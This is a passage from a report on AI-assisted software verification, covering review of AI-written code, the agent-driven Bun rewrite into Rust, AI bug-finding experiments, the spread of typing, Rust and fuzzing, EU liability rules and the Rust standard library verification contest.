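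The company was an unusually favourable place to adopt AI, with no limits on tool spending and many new codebases. Evidence on review from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organizations. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a human review, and the median gap between these and AI-assisted ones was 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied another sample of open-source projects and found that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review.

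Less evidence exists about the quality of the resulting code. Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, summarizes an experiment with 151 professional developers in which AI help cut the median task time by 31%. Other developers then extended the code without AI, and they were not significantly slower or worse at it than a control group extending code written without AI. This is reassuring about maintenance, but a developer had worked closely on each of those programs, which is becoming less common.

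### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. The agents took 11 days, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used an unreleased Anthropic model.

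The change added more than a million lines. Reading them would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a working year, at an assumed 500 lines an hour. The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines in a minute, which would take one person more than two and a half hours to read. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but spent much of his effort checking that the review process worked.

In that process, two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the program would free a piece of memory while another library was still using it, then free it again.

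The other main check was Bun's test suite, which makes over a million comparisons between expected and actual results. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it needed no changes to test the Rust version. Sumner merged the Rust version once it passed every test on all six platforms. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand.

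Bun has since fixed 19 known regressions, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs code inside an `assert` check in every version of a program, but the agents replaced `assert` with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of the version that users receive, along with any code inside it. One such check contained the code that kept the development server's list of files up to date, so the feature worked in developers' builds but sometimes failed for users. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

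Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change this large, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic put it into Claude Code in June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by searching his installed copy, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. The new version is therefore in wide use, though this does not show that it is correct.

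Bun is strong evidence that a team can ship code it hasn't fully read or proved correct. At the rough rates from the earlier projects, supervising a proof that Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust have no run-time errors would have cost up to about $655,000, and a proof like the one for xv6 would have cost about $19.5 million. But few AI-written programs start with a working predecessor and a million checks of what the program should do. The old version of Bun served as a specification, much like the slow, simple programs de Moura recommends, and a new product has nothing comparable.

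### Twenty-one known bugs

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared four ways of using AI to find logic bugs, which are violations of a rule the program is supposed to follow. A logic bug need not cause a crash. For example, an image decoder might return a picture of the right size with the wrong colours.

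The researchers chose 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026 in the SQLite database, an image library and two compression libraries. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix. To score, the model had to produce an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each.

In the code review trials, an agent read the code and looked for mistakes. In the informal proof trials, it tried to argue step by step that the code was correct, without machine checking, and looked for where the argument failed. Fuzzing ran the program on many generated inputs. Symbolic execution follows a program with unknowns in place of actual values and uses a solver to find inputs that would reach a given point. The researchers tried each method with and without telling the model which rule the code violated.

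| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Knowing the rule made much more difference than choosing between review and informal proof. With the rule, the model found nine more bugs by review and 13 more by informal proof, and the two methods differed by only one bug. A specification can therefore be worth writing even if nobody proves that the program meets it.

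This weakens the case for the last step. In the worked example with cheap proof and upkeep, verification cost $90,000 and saved the developer $150,000. Suppose that writing and maintaining the specification accounts for $50,000 of the cost, and that giving the specification to an AI reviewer saves $105,000. The proof would then add $40,000 in costs and $45,000 in savings. It would still be worth doing, but only just. (The split is invented.)

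The comparison probably exaggerates how much a specification would help in practice. The researchers already knew which rule each bug violated, so by supplying that rule they showed the model roughly where to look. A team that writes its specification in advance has to think of the right rule among perhaps hundreds. Finding an input that breaks a rule is also easier than proving that no such input exists.

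Some of the models may also have remembered the bugs. When asked about them without seeing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Mythos 5.2, a newer model than the one in the main comparison, found 15 of the 21 by code review without the rule. It found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled. That is still a large improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found none of those nine and only one of the 21 overall.

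A fuzzer usually detects only crashes, so it needs a rule to detect wrong results. Even with the rule, fuzzing found only one bug, which suggests that it seldom reached the right inputs. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a way to reach them more often. An AI system infers rules and writes them into the program as checks, and the fuzzer then favours inputs that come closer to breaking one. On two sets of known vulnerabilities, this method found between 34% and 370% more bugs than leading AI agents did.

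Property-based testing benefits from stated rules in the same way. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe, Hatfield-Dodds and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties from a Python library's code and documentation and then tests them. Anthropic reports that the agent found hundreds of potential bugs in widely used libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, and that people then had to review these bugs laboriously to weed out false alarms.

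### Reports that somebody has to check

AI review moves some of the human work from reading code to reading bug reports. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview searched 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had examined 1,900 of them by late May, and that 1,726 (91%) were real. The firms probably received the most convincing candidates, so the rate for the rest may be lower. At an hour each, checking the other 21,119 would take more than ten person-years.

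The model was worse at judging how serious a bug was. Eight of the bugs it rated critical later received a public identifier, and only one of those kept the rating. In one case, an attacker would have needed to already have a privileged internal credential to exploit the bug. Such requirements depend on how people install and run the software, so a reviewer can't easily learn them from the source code.

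The AI tool Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, but the curl project rejected four of them, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, still says that AI tools are far better at finding mistakes than older code analysers. Other AI tools had already helped to remove two or three hundred bugs from curl, so Mythos may have had few left to find.

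### What a solver finds in AI-written code

An automatic solver can also look for bugs without a proof that the whole program is correct. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven language models 500 programming tasks each, producing 3,500 pieces of code. The tasks involved memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and the handling of untrusted input. Their own tool, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the results as vulnerable. For 1,055 of them, the Z3 solver produced specific values that would trigger the fault.

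A typical example is a C program that reserves memory for *n* integers of four bytes each. If the computer calculates 4 × *n* with 32 bits, results of 2³² or more wrap round. Z3 finds that this happens when *n* = 2³⁰ + 1. The product should be 2³² + 4 but wraps round to 4, so the program reserves four bytes and then writes more than a billion integers. The safe version checks the size of *n* first.

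Six conventional analysis tools together detected only two of 90 such faults in a smaller set of programs. The models recognized 70 of 89 faults (79%) when asked to review their own faulty code. Telling them beforehand to write secure code lowered the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. At least for these faults, having the same model review its code is therefore much more useful than telling it beforehand to write secure code.

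The headline figure of 55.8% is weak evidence about AI-written code in general. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind COBALT, chose tasks where security mistakes are likely and tested mostly cheaper or older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly half of the flagged programs only matched a suspicious pattern, without a solver's confirmation. The comparison with other tools favours COBALT because it counts only faults that COBALT had found. The self-review test included no correct programs, so it doesn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms.

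Even a value supplied by Z3 proves only that the fault exists in the solver's model of the program. On a typical 64-bit computer, C would use 64 bits to multiply *n* by the size of an integer, so setting *n* to 2³⁰ + 1 would not cause an overflow. The model also lets *n* take any value, but the rest of a real program might never allow one that large. Blain and Noiseux did demonstrate six of seven selected faults by running the code. Four were memory errors, and the other two exposed a password and the contents of a database.

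The study supports using solvers at the Silver level. It doesn't support the paper's claim that proof is the only adequate check, because a model found most of the same faults just by rereading its code.

### The four methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | How it fails | How its cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | People who understand the code and its purpose | That a change makes sense and is what the team wanted | Reviewers fall behind and approve code they haven't read closely | In people's time, with the amount of code |
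| AI review | Source code; stated rules help a great deal | Specific bugs, often with an input that triggers them | Missed bugs, false alarms and exaggerated severity | In model fees, with the amount of code; in people's time, with the number of reports |
| Testing and fuzzing | A program that runs, and a way to recognize a wrong result | That a bug exists, or that the inputs tried cause no detected failure | Rare inputs, and wrong results that no test checks for | In computing, with the number of inputs; rarer bugs cost more to find |
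| Proof | A specification and an environment model | That a property holds for every allowed input | A wrong or incomplete specification, false assumptions, or no proof found | In computing and expert time, with the difficulty of the property and the number of changes |

Of the four methods, only human review routinely involves asking whether the team should have made the change at all. It is also the only one whose main requirement, human effort, AI has done little to reduce. The methods work best together. Bun's developers used AI review, tests and a stricter compiler, and have since added continuous fuzzing of every parser.

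Proof also differs from the others in how it responds to failure. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a programmer who can't get a feature to work can often change what the feature does, but nobody may repair a proof by changing the theorem. A team that has nearly finished its tests has most of their benefit, while a team that has nearly finished a proof may discover that the theorem is false. (That is useful to know, but it isn't the guarantee the team wanted.)

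### Whether more computing power helps testing as much as proof

Cheaper computing does little to give proof an advantage over testing for common bugs, because a team can spend the same money on more tests. If one random input in a million triggers a bug, three million random inputs will expose it with a probability of about 95%. A fast program can process that many in a few seconds, and no proof could match that speed.

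Random testing is unlikely to find very rare bugs, even with far more computing. Bun has run its parsers on 100 billion generated inputs, which has led to around 15 fixes. But if a program fails only when a 64-bit number in its input has one particular value, the same number of purely random inputs would have about a one in 184 million chance of finding that value. A thousand times as much computing would improve the odds only to about one in 184,000. If the program simply compares the input with a fixed number, a solver can find the value from the comparison immediately.

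Fuzzers can do much better than random guessing if they get feedback. If the program compares the number one byte at a time, and the fuzzer can detect each correct byte, it needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts. Better guidance therefore helps far more here than faster computers, and AI can supply some of that guidance.

Testing can also miss bugs that appear only with large inputs, because fuzzers tend to use small ones, which let them run many more tests in the same time. In a joint project, Anthropic and Theorem had Claude turn existing fuzz tests into specifications and try to prove them. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* (2026) reports that this exposed flaws that conventional testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appears only with almost 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. A proof doesn't have to run the program, so the size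 of the input matters much less.

The returns to testing also diminish. Suppose a program has ten bugs that each appear on one input in 1,000, ten more that each appear on one in 10,000, and so on. Finding each further group takes about ten times as many inputs as the group before it, so if computing becomes ten times cheaper, a team can find ten more bugs for the same money. A completed proof excludes every bug that violates its specification, however rare.

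Extra computing doesn't guarantee a completed proof. A solver can search for days without finding an answer, and in the study by Ye and colleagues, the best agent failed on 16 of 43 projects. Spending the same money on tests would have provided at least some assurance about those projects.

More computing power also allows more AI reviews. If one review misses 21% of faults, as in the self-review test, two independent reviews would together miss about 4.5%. But two copies of the same model aren't independent and may well overlook the same faults. Some of Bun's regressions got past two reviewers, presumably because code that looks the same in Zig and Rust misled both. In Anthropic's experiment, the large gains came from newer models, and it is unclear how much repeated reviews by an older model would have helped.

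So the argument holds where users run into bugs by chance, as Hoare assumed, but not where an attacker can construct the one input that breaks the program. It applies to a company's internal holiday planner but not to an image decoder that opens files from strangers.

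## Developer incentives and the precedents of typing, memory-safe languages and fuzzing

Kleppmann suggests that so few developers verify their software partly because the harm from bugs can fall on other people, which economists call an externality. For example, an attacker who gets into a phone through a faulty image decoder harms the phone's owner, but the programmer who wrote the decoder may lose nothing.

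### Why a developer may turn down a cheap proof

In the earlier example with cheap proof and upkeep, spending $90,000 on verification halves a $1 million loss, a net gain of $410,000 for the developer and users together. Verification pays for a developer who bears 30% of the losses. But a developer who bears 10% saves only $50,000 and will decline, even though users would save $450,000. A free proof wouldn't change this decision, because the specification and upkeep would still cost $70,000.

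Users could in principle get the developer to verify by covering the $40,000 shortfall. But with 100,000 users, each stands to gain $4.50, which isn't worth an hour spent finding out what a proof covers. Buyers who can't tell a strong proof from an empty one have no reason to pay more for either. Some victims also never chose the product, such as patients whose records leak from a hospital's system.

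The externality is only part of the explanation. Kleppmann adds that verification was too expensive even for a developer who bore every loss. This holds in the worked example, where proof by hand cost $560,000, more than the $500,000 of losses it would have prevented. If proof costs $90,000, whether it is worth paying for can depend on the developer's share of the losses.

Developers may also adopt a method that mainly protects users if it saves developers time. A developer who bears 10% of the losses would profit from verification if it also saved more than 400 hours of review at $100 an hour. Static typing, memory-safe languages and fuzzing are useful precedents because all three reduce bugs and took years to spread.

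### Static typing

A static type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects it if it uses a value in the wrong way. Plain JavaScript has no such checker. If a programmer writes a function to add two numbers and passes it the number 3 and the text "0", JavaScript joins them as text and produces "30". If the programmer declares that both inputs must be numbers, a type checker flags the call.

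Languages with compulsory types are much older than JavaScript, but in the 2010s programmers gained a convenient way to add types to existing programs gradually. Microsoft released TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional types, in 2012, and Python gained a standard notation for optional types in 2015. When a TypeScript programmer leaves out a type and the checker can't infer it, the checker allows any type.

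Gao, Bird and Barr estimated in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017) how many bugs type declarations would catch. They sampled 400 bugs from 398 public JavaScript projects, went back to the code just before each fix, and spent up to ten minutes adding types around the faulty lines. TypeScript and Flow, a rival from Facebook, each detected 15% of the bugs. The estimate is conservative in that most of these bugs had probably survived testing and review. But it could be too high in other ways, because the researchers knew where each bug was and assumed that developers would have added types throughout their code and fixed every error the checker reported.

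If losses were proportional to the number of bugs, types would save the developer in the worked example $1,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.3 = $45,000. That is less than a third of what full verification saves, but types cost far less to add. *To type or not to type* (Colyer, 2017) quotes an industry reader who calls a 10% cut in bugs "a no-brainer" unless it doubles development time or something similar. Types also give programmers better code completion and documentation, regardless of who pays for the bugs.

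TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025, according to GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025). One reason is that popular web frameworks such as Next.js and Angular now create new projects in TypeScript by default, so many programmers get a type checker without deciding to adopt one.

GitHub also credits AI. It cites an academic finding that 94% of the compilation errors in AI-written code were type-check failures, and invites readers to imagine 94% of their failures disappearing. That misreads the figure, which covers only errors that a compiler already catches and excludes code that compiles but gives the wrong answer.

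Data on what AI users choose are more informative. TypeScript was the main language in 35% of repositories created in 2026 that showed signs of AI agents and 24% of those that didn't, according to @IT's report on GitHub's annual survey. GitHub attributes the gap to developers preferring languages in which they can check an agent's output. But the gap was almost as large among older repositories, at 27% against 17%, and developers chose the language for many of those before coding agents were common. Part of the gap probably comes from the kind of developer who uses agents.

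Types may help the model itself. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* argues that declaring a variable to be text rules out every operation that doesn't apply to text, which leaves the model fewer ways to go wrong. In GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era*, Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead architect, instead emphasizes how much of a language the model has seen. He says AI's ability to write a language is proportional to that exposure, so new languages start at a disadvantage. If he is right, AI could slow the spread of languages designed for proof, such as Dafny and SPARK, because little code exists in them.

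Typing is still far from universal. In a JetBrains survey of 28,945 developers, 65% used Python, which doesn't enforce types unless a team runs a separate checker (@IT, *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？*). In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 62% used JavaScript and 43.8% used TypeScript (Pplware, *Quais são as linguagens de programação mais usadas em 2026?*). TypeScript took about 14 years to reach that share, even though it is free, has a powerful sponsor and offers immediate benefits.

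### Memory-safe languages

Lisp began managing memory for programmers in the late 1950s, and Java made the approach mainstream in the 1990s. Operating systems stayed in C and C++ because their developers needed direct control of memory and predictable speed. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, gives similar control, and its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory.

Android provides the best evidence of what happens when a large system switches to memory-safe languages. Google began to prioritize memory-safe code there in 2019. Memory errors then fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports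 that their share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

Google achieved this by writing much of its new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code in place, where flaws become rarer as people find and fix them. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's Android developers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. About 4% of Android's Rust is unsafe Rust, so even the new code is only partly guaranteed to be memory-safe.

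Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one, or 0.2 per million, and fixed it before release. One vulnerability is too few for a precise ratio, and newer code has had less time for its flaws to surface, but neither limitation could plausibly explain such a large difference.

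Rust's effect on Google's own development work matters more for the incentive argument. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. Many of the same people write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but teams may choose Rust for cleaner or easier jobs. If even half of the difference is due to the language, Google has a reason to use Rust regardless of how much vulnerabilities harm its users.

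Governments have also encouraged the change. Google (2025) points out that security agencies, including the NSA and CISA in the US, recognize Rust. In November 2022, the NSA published advice to move to memory-safe languages. Google had started three years earlier, so in Android's case the advice can only have reinforced an existing decision.

### Fuzzing

Dennis Ritchie, who co-created Unix, once fed a line of 2,000 characters to every program in one of its main directories, and many crashed. His colleague Douglas McIlroy recalls that "nobody was moved to fix the offenders" (quoted in McVoy, 2022).

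Fuzzing became a research method after noise on a telephone line during a storm added stray characters to what a researcher was typing and crashed several programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So then wrote a program called fuzz to generate random characters, and tried it on 88 standard programs across seven versions of Unix (*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, 1989). On the versions they tested fully, about a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or stopped responding.

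Miller and colleagues considered formal verification of all these programs too onerous, and offered fuzzing as an easy addition to existing tests. It was easy mainly because nobody had to specify what each program should do. A program failed only if it crashed or hung, which is a fault in almost any program.

The paper came out in 1990, and the team gave away the tool, the inputs that caused crashes and suggested fixes. In 1995 they tested nine versions of Unix, and *Classic Fuzz Command Line* describes the results as better, "but just not enough better". The free fixes evidently weren't enough to make vendors repair everything. *Fuzz Revisited*, by Miller, Koski and colleagues, reports that GNU and Linux programs, many of them written by volunteers, were noticeably more reliable than the commercial ones. This fits poorly with the simple theory that paying customers give companies a reason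 to fix bugs. One possible explanation is that the volunteers used their own programs and so experienced the crashes themselves.

Fuzzing became routine for important open-source software only when somebody else paid for it. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read the memory of many of the world's web servers. Serebryany's *OSS-Fuzz* gives Heartbleed as the reason Google started its free fuzzing service. Google launched the service, also called OSS-Fuzz, in December 2016 and runs the tests on its own computers. It combines fuzzing with sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors as they happen, even those that would not have crashed the program.

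Fuzzing gives developers quick feedback. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes a memory error in FreeType, a library that displays text on more than a billion devices. The OSS-Fuzz service found the error a few hours after the change that caused it, and a developer fixed it the same day. Five months after the launch, 47 projects had joined and Google was offering rewards to projects that adopted fuzzing, according to *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017). By May 2025 the service had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

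Someone still has to write a fuzz target, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the right function, but AI has made this easier. The Hacker News (2024) reports that AI-written targets increased the amount of code that tests reached in 272 C and C++ projects and exposed an OpenSSL flaw that had probably existed for two decades. Since July 2026, Google has also offered AI-written patches for the memory errors that OSS-Fuzz finds. Its engineers personally review the patches for now, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026). Developers whose projects use OSS-Fuzz therefore need little effort to start fuzzing, find bugs or even repair some of them.

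This falls well short of fuzzing by default. OSS-Fuzz accepts only open-source projects that have many users or matter to the world's infrastructure. Enrolment doesn't guarantee good tests, either. In December 2024 a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework that had been in OSS-Fuzz for years (described in GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*).

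### Verification on the same five features

The three histories suggest five features that help a method to spread. The ratings below are rough judgements and include, for comparison, two methods that didn't spread: fuzzing as it stood in 1990, and code contracts, which Wayne describes as still niche. Microsoft added contracts to its .NET platform around 2010 but left them out of newer versions.

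| Method | Cheap to start | Useful in part | Quick feedback | Needs no product specification | Powerful sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual typing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Memory-safe languages for new code | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuzzing through OSS-Fuzz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuzzing in 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
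| Silver, without AI | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Silver, with AI | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Gold, without AI | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Gold, with AI | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

AI reduces the effort of starting at both levels, but the rating is only "partly" because a team with a million lines of Python can't start in a language built for proof, as Philipp did. Verification gives slower feedback than a type checker, and a failed proof is harder to interpret than a type error.

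Developers can adopt Silver one module at a time, much as they can Rust. Gold is harder to divide up, because a rule such as "nobody gets in with the wrong password" may depend on code in many modules. Gold also shares a weakness with code contracts, which is that somebody has to choose the rule. Types are specifications too, but programmers can usually write them in a word or two and benefit immediately in the editor.

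A sponsor for verification may be emerging among the start-ups and large technology companies that now invest in it. None of them yet offers ordinary developers an equivalent of Google's OSS-Fuzz, which provides projects with computing and much of the labour for free.

These ratings are based on a few cases and were assigned by someone who already knew the outcomes, so they can't show which features are essential. They do suggest watching for a change in defaults at the Silver level. TypeScript gained users when frameworks made it the default for new projects. Silver could spread in the same way if the developers of a popular language shipped a prover that ran by default and an AI system repaired most of the failures. A similar change in defaults would not supply the specifications that Gold requires.

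### Law, certification, insurance and procurement

Governments could change developers' incentives by making them bear more of the losses from defective software. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does this more directly than any earlier European law on software. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it extends this liability to software and AI, as Inside Privacy explains. Courts can order access to evidence and can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption, according to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*.

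Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December (Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*). The first member state adopted its law around the start of the year (CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*). In June only about a third had published draft bills (Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), so some may well miss the deadline. It will take years of court cases to show how much the new rules raise *d*.

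If the Directive raised the developer's share in the worked example from 10% to 20%, verification would save the developer $100,000, slightly more than its $90,000 cost. But the Directive entitles individuals to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. A company whose online shop fails for a day can't use it to recover lost sales, so *d* may hardly change for much business software.

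Liability without fault also doesn't favour proof over other methods. The developer owes the same amount for a harmful bug whether testing, review or a proof failed to prevent it, and so will choose whichever method reduces liability at the lowest cost. A proof could help to rebut a presumption of defect, but only if it covers the property at issue. If skipping verification counted as gross negligence, as Gross suggests it might, developers would have a more direct incentive to use proof, because a court would then ask which precautions they had taken.

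The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with software in them. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and handle new ones throughout a support period, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. These duties raise the cost of a security bug to the company that ships it, but they don't require a formal proof. For most products the manufacturer may assess its own compliance, so a company could sensibly respond with Rust and fuzzing alone.

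Aviation does reward proof specifically. Regulators accept DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, as a way to show that software is fit for certification. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some of the standard's objectives with formal analysis instead of tests or reviews. Airbus has used proofs in place of unit tests for parts of its flight software. Developers still have to run some tests on the real hardware. This incentive works even where *d* is zero, but it applies to a very small share of the world's software, and other industries would need their own rules for deciding which tests a proof can replace.

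Insurers could in principle charge less to cover verified software. To set the discount, they would need to know how often verified and unverified products lead to claims, and too few verified products exist to provide that data. Most cyber insurance covers companies that use software, so a discount would affect developers only if those companies then demanded verified products.

Large buyers can ask for proofs, as the US government did in the Orange Book, with little success. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced it, also reserves its top level for products with a formally verified design, and few products have reached that level. Those requirements date from when proofs took much more work. A buyer could now ask for much less, such as a proof that the code handling untrusted input has no run-time errors, and recheck it by running the prover.

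## Verifying shared open-source code

A product's maker writes only part of its code, and much of the rest usually comes from open-source libraries that thousands of other products also use. One proof about such a library could serve all of them, so shared libraries are the most likely place for verification to become routine first.

### Why one user rarely pays for everyone's proof

A published proof about open-source code is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can easily be shut out. Suppose the $1 million loss in the worked example comes from a free library, and 10,000 companies share the loss equally. Verification would cost $90,000 and save the companies $500,000 in total. But each company would save only $50, so no single company would pay for the proof, and the volunteers who maintain the library may bear none of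 the losses.

The problem is smaller if one user is very large. A company that bears a fifth of the losses would save $100,000, so it would gain by paying the full $90,000 even though everyone else benefits for free. This may help explain why large technology companies have paid for much of the work so far.

Libraries also suit verification because their interfaces are stable. Other programs depend on how a library's functions behave, so maintainers try to keep that behaviour fixed even when they rewrite the code. This means a specification can last for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine, which has a well-defined job, and a user interface to the seat, which is partly a matter of taste. Most widely shared libraries are more like databases in this respect.

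### The Rust standard library

In November 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the Rust Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Rust programming language, launched a contest to verify the language's standard library. Nearly every Rust program uses this library, which supplies basic parts such as lists, text and arithmetic.

The Rust standard library needs checking because it relies heavily on unsafe Rust, which lets programmers read from a raw memory address, for example, but leaves them to make sure the address is valid. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues) counts about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library and another 3,000 that contain unsafe code but have a safe interface. A mistake in any of these can break memory safety in a program even if its author wrote no unsafe code. Developers have reported more than 74 such flaws over the past three years.

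The contest divides the work into challenges, each with a target part of the library, the assumptions a proof may make, the criteria for success and a cash reward. Contributors submit their proofs to a separate copy of the library, where a committee reviews them. Under the contest rules, *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, a solution may not change how the library behaves at run time unless the official library has adopted the same change. By mid-2026 there were 29 challenges, and at least 21 outside contributors had submitted more than 450 pull requests. AWS's Michael Tautschnig was due to announce the winners of the latest challenges in September, according to the RustConf (2026) programme.

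The contest accepts four tools. Kani and ESBMC are model checkers that work on code instead of designs. Flux adds numerical limits to Rust's types, and VeriFast checks detailed proofs about pointers. Four more tools are under review, including Verus.

For the first year, contributors wrote nearly everything by hand, and by October 2025 progress had stalled with only a small fraction of the library covered. The Kani team then built Autoharness, which generates the set-up for each proof automatically. For example, one library function shifts the bits of a number to the left. Shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places or more could cause trouble, so the function wraps the shift around, and a shift of 33 places becomes a shift of one. Autoharness writes a short program that calls the function with an unknown number and an unknown shift, and Kani checks all 2⁶⁴ combinations at once by reasoning about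 formulas.

Cook and colleagues report what happened when Autoharness went through the library's 33,955 functions:

| Result | Functions |
|---|---|
| Kani verified the function | 11,970 |
| Kani's check failed, for example because it ran out of time | 4,778 |
| Skipped because the function is generic (works on many types of data) | 9,635 |
| Skipped because Kani can't generate suitable inputs | 3,826 |
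| Skipped because the function belongs to Kani itself | 3,246 |
| Skipped for other reasons | 500 |

Kani has verified about 35% of the functions through conventional automation. The team has also tried using language models to turn programmers' safety comments into contracts, but people still have to review the results.

### What the Rust proofs assert

The proofs mainly cover undefined behaviour, meaning actions for which the language sets no rules, so the compiled program may do anything. Kani checks for several kinds, such as reading outside a list, following an invalid pointer and using uninitialized memory. It doesn't check for data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination, or for violations of Rust's rules about when two pointers may refer to the same data. The proofs are therefore somewhat weaker than Silver, and for most functions they don't show that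 the answer is right.

Only 989 functions, about 3% of the library, have proofs against a written contract. The other proofs are less useful when the function is unsafe. Programmers usually mark a function as unsafe because some inputs would be dangerous, yet Kani passed 622 unsafe functions on every possible input without any precondition. Either these functions are harmless or the danger is a kind Kani can't detect. Cook and colleagues treat them as candidates for human review.

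Loops also limit what Kani can prove. Kani normally unrolls a loop a fixed number of times and reports a failure if the loop might need more. Contributors can avoid this failure by restricting the proof to short inputs. A VeriFast proof of the library's linked list, by contrast, covers lists of any length. Each element of a linked list holds the addresses of its neighbours, so a careless insertion can make the list circle back on itself or leave an address pointing at freed memory. The proof describes a well-formed list and shows that 19 functions preserve this form. One of them adds an element to the front and must leave a well-formed list that is exactly one element longer.

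The contest has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) takes this as an endorsement of the library's existing tests. That is partly fair, but 85% of the functions that Autoharness verified contain no unsafe code themselves, and the generic functions it skips include much of the code for handling collections. Any remaining bugs may be concentrated in code the tools can't yet handle. The lack of new vulnerabilities suggests that *r*, the share of losses removed in the cost condition, is low for the functions proved so far.

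The work did expose some lesser faults, including incorrect safety comments and two bugs in functions that process several numbers at once. Contributors found those two bugs with random tests, not proofs.

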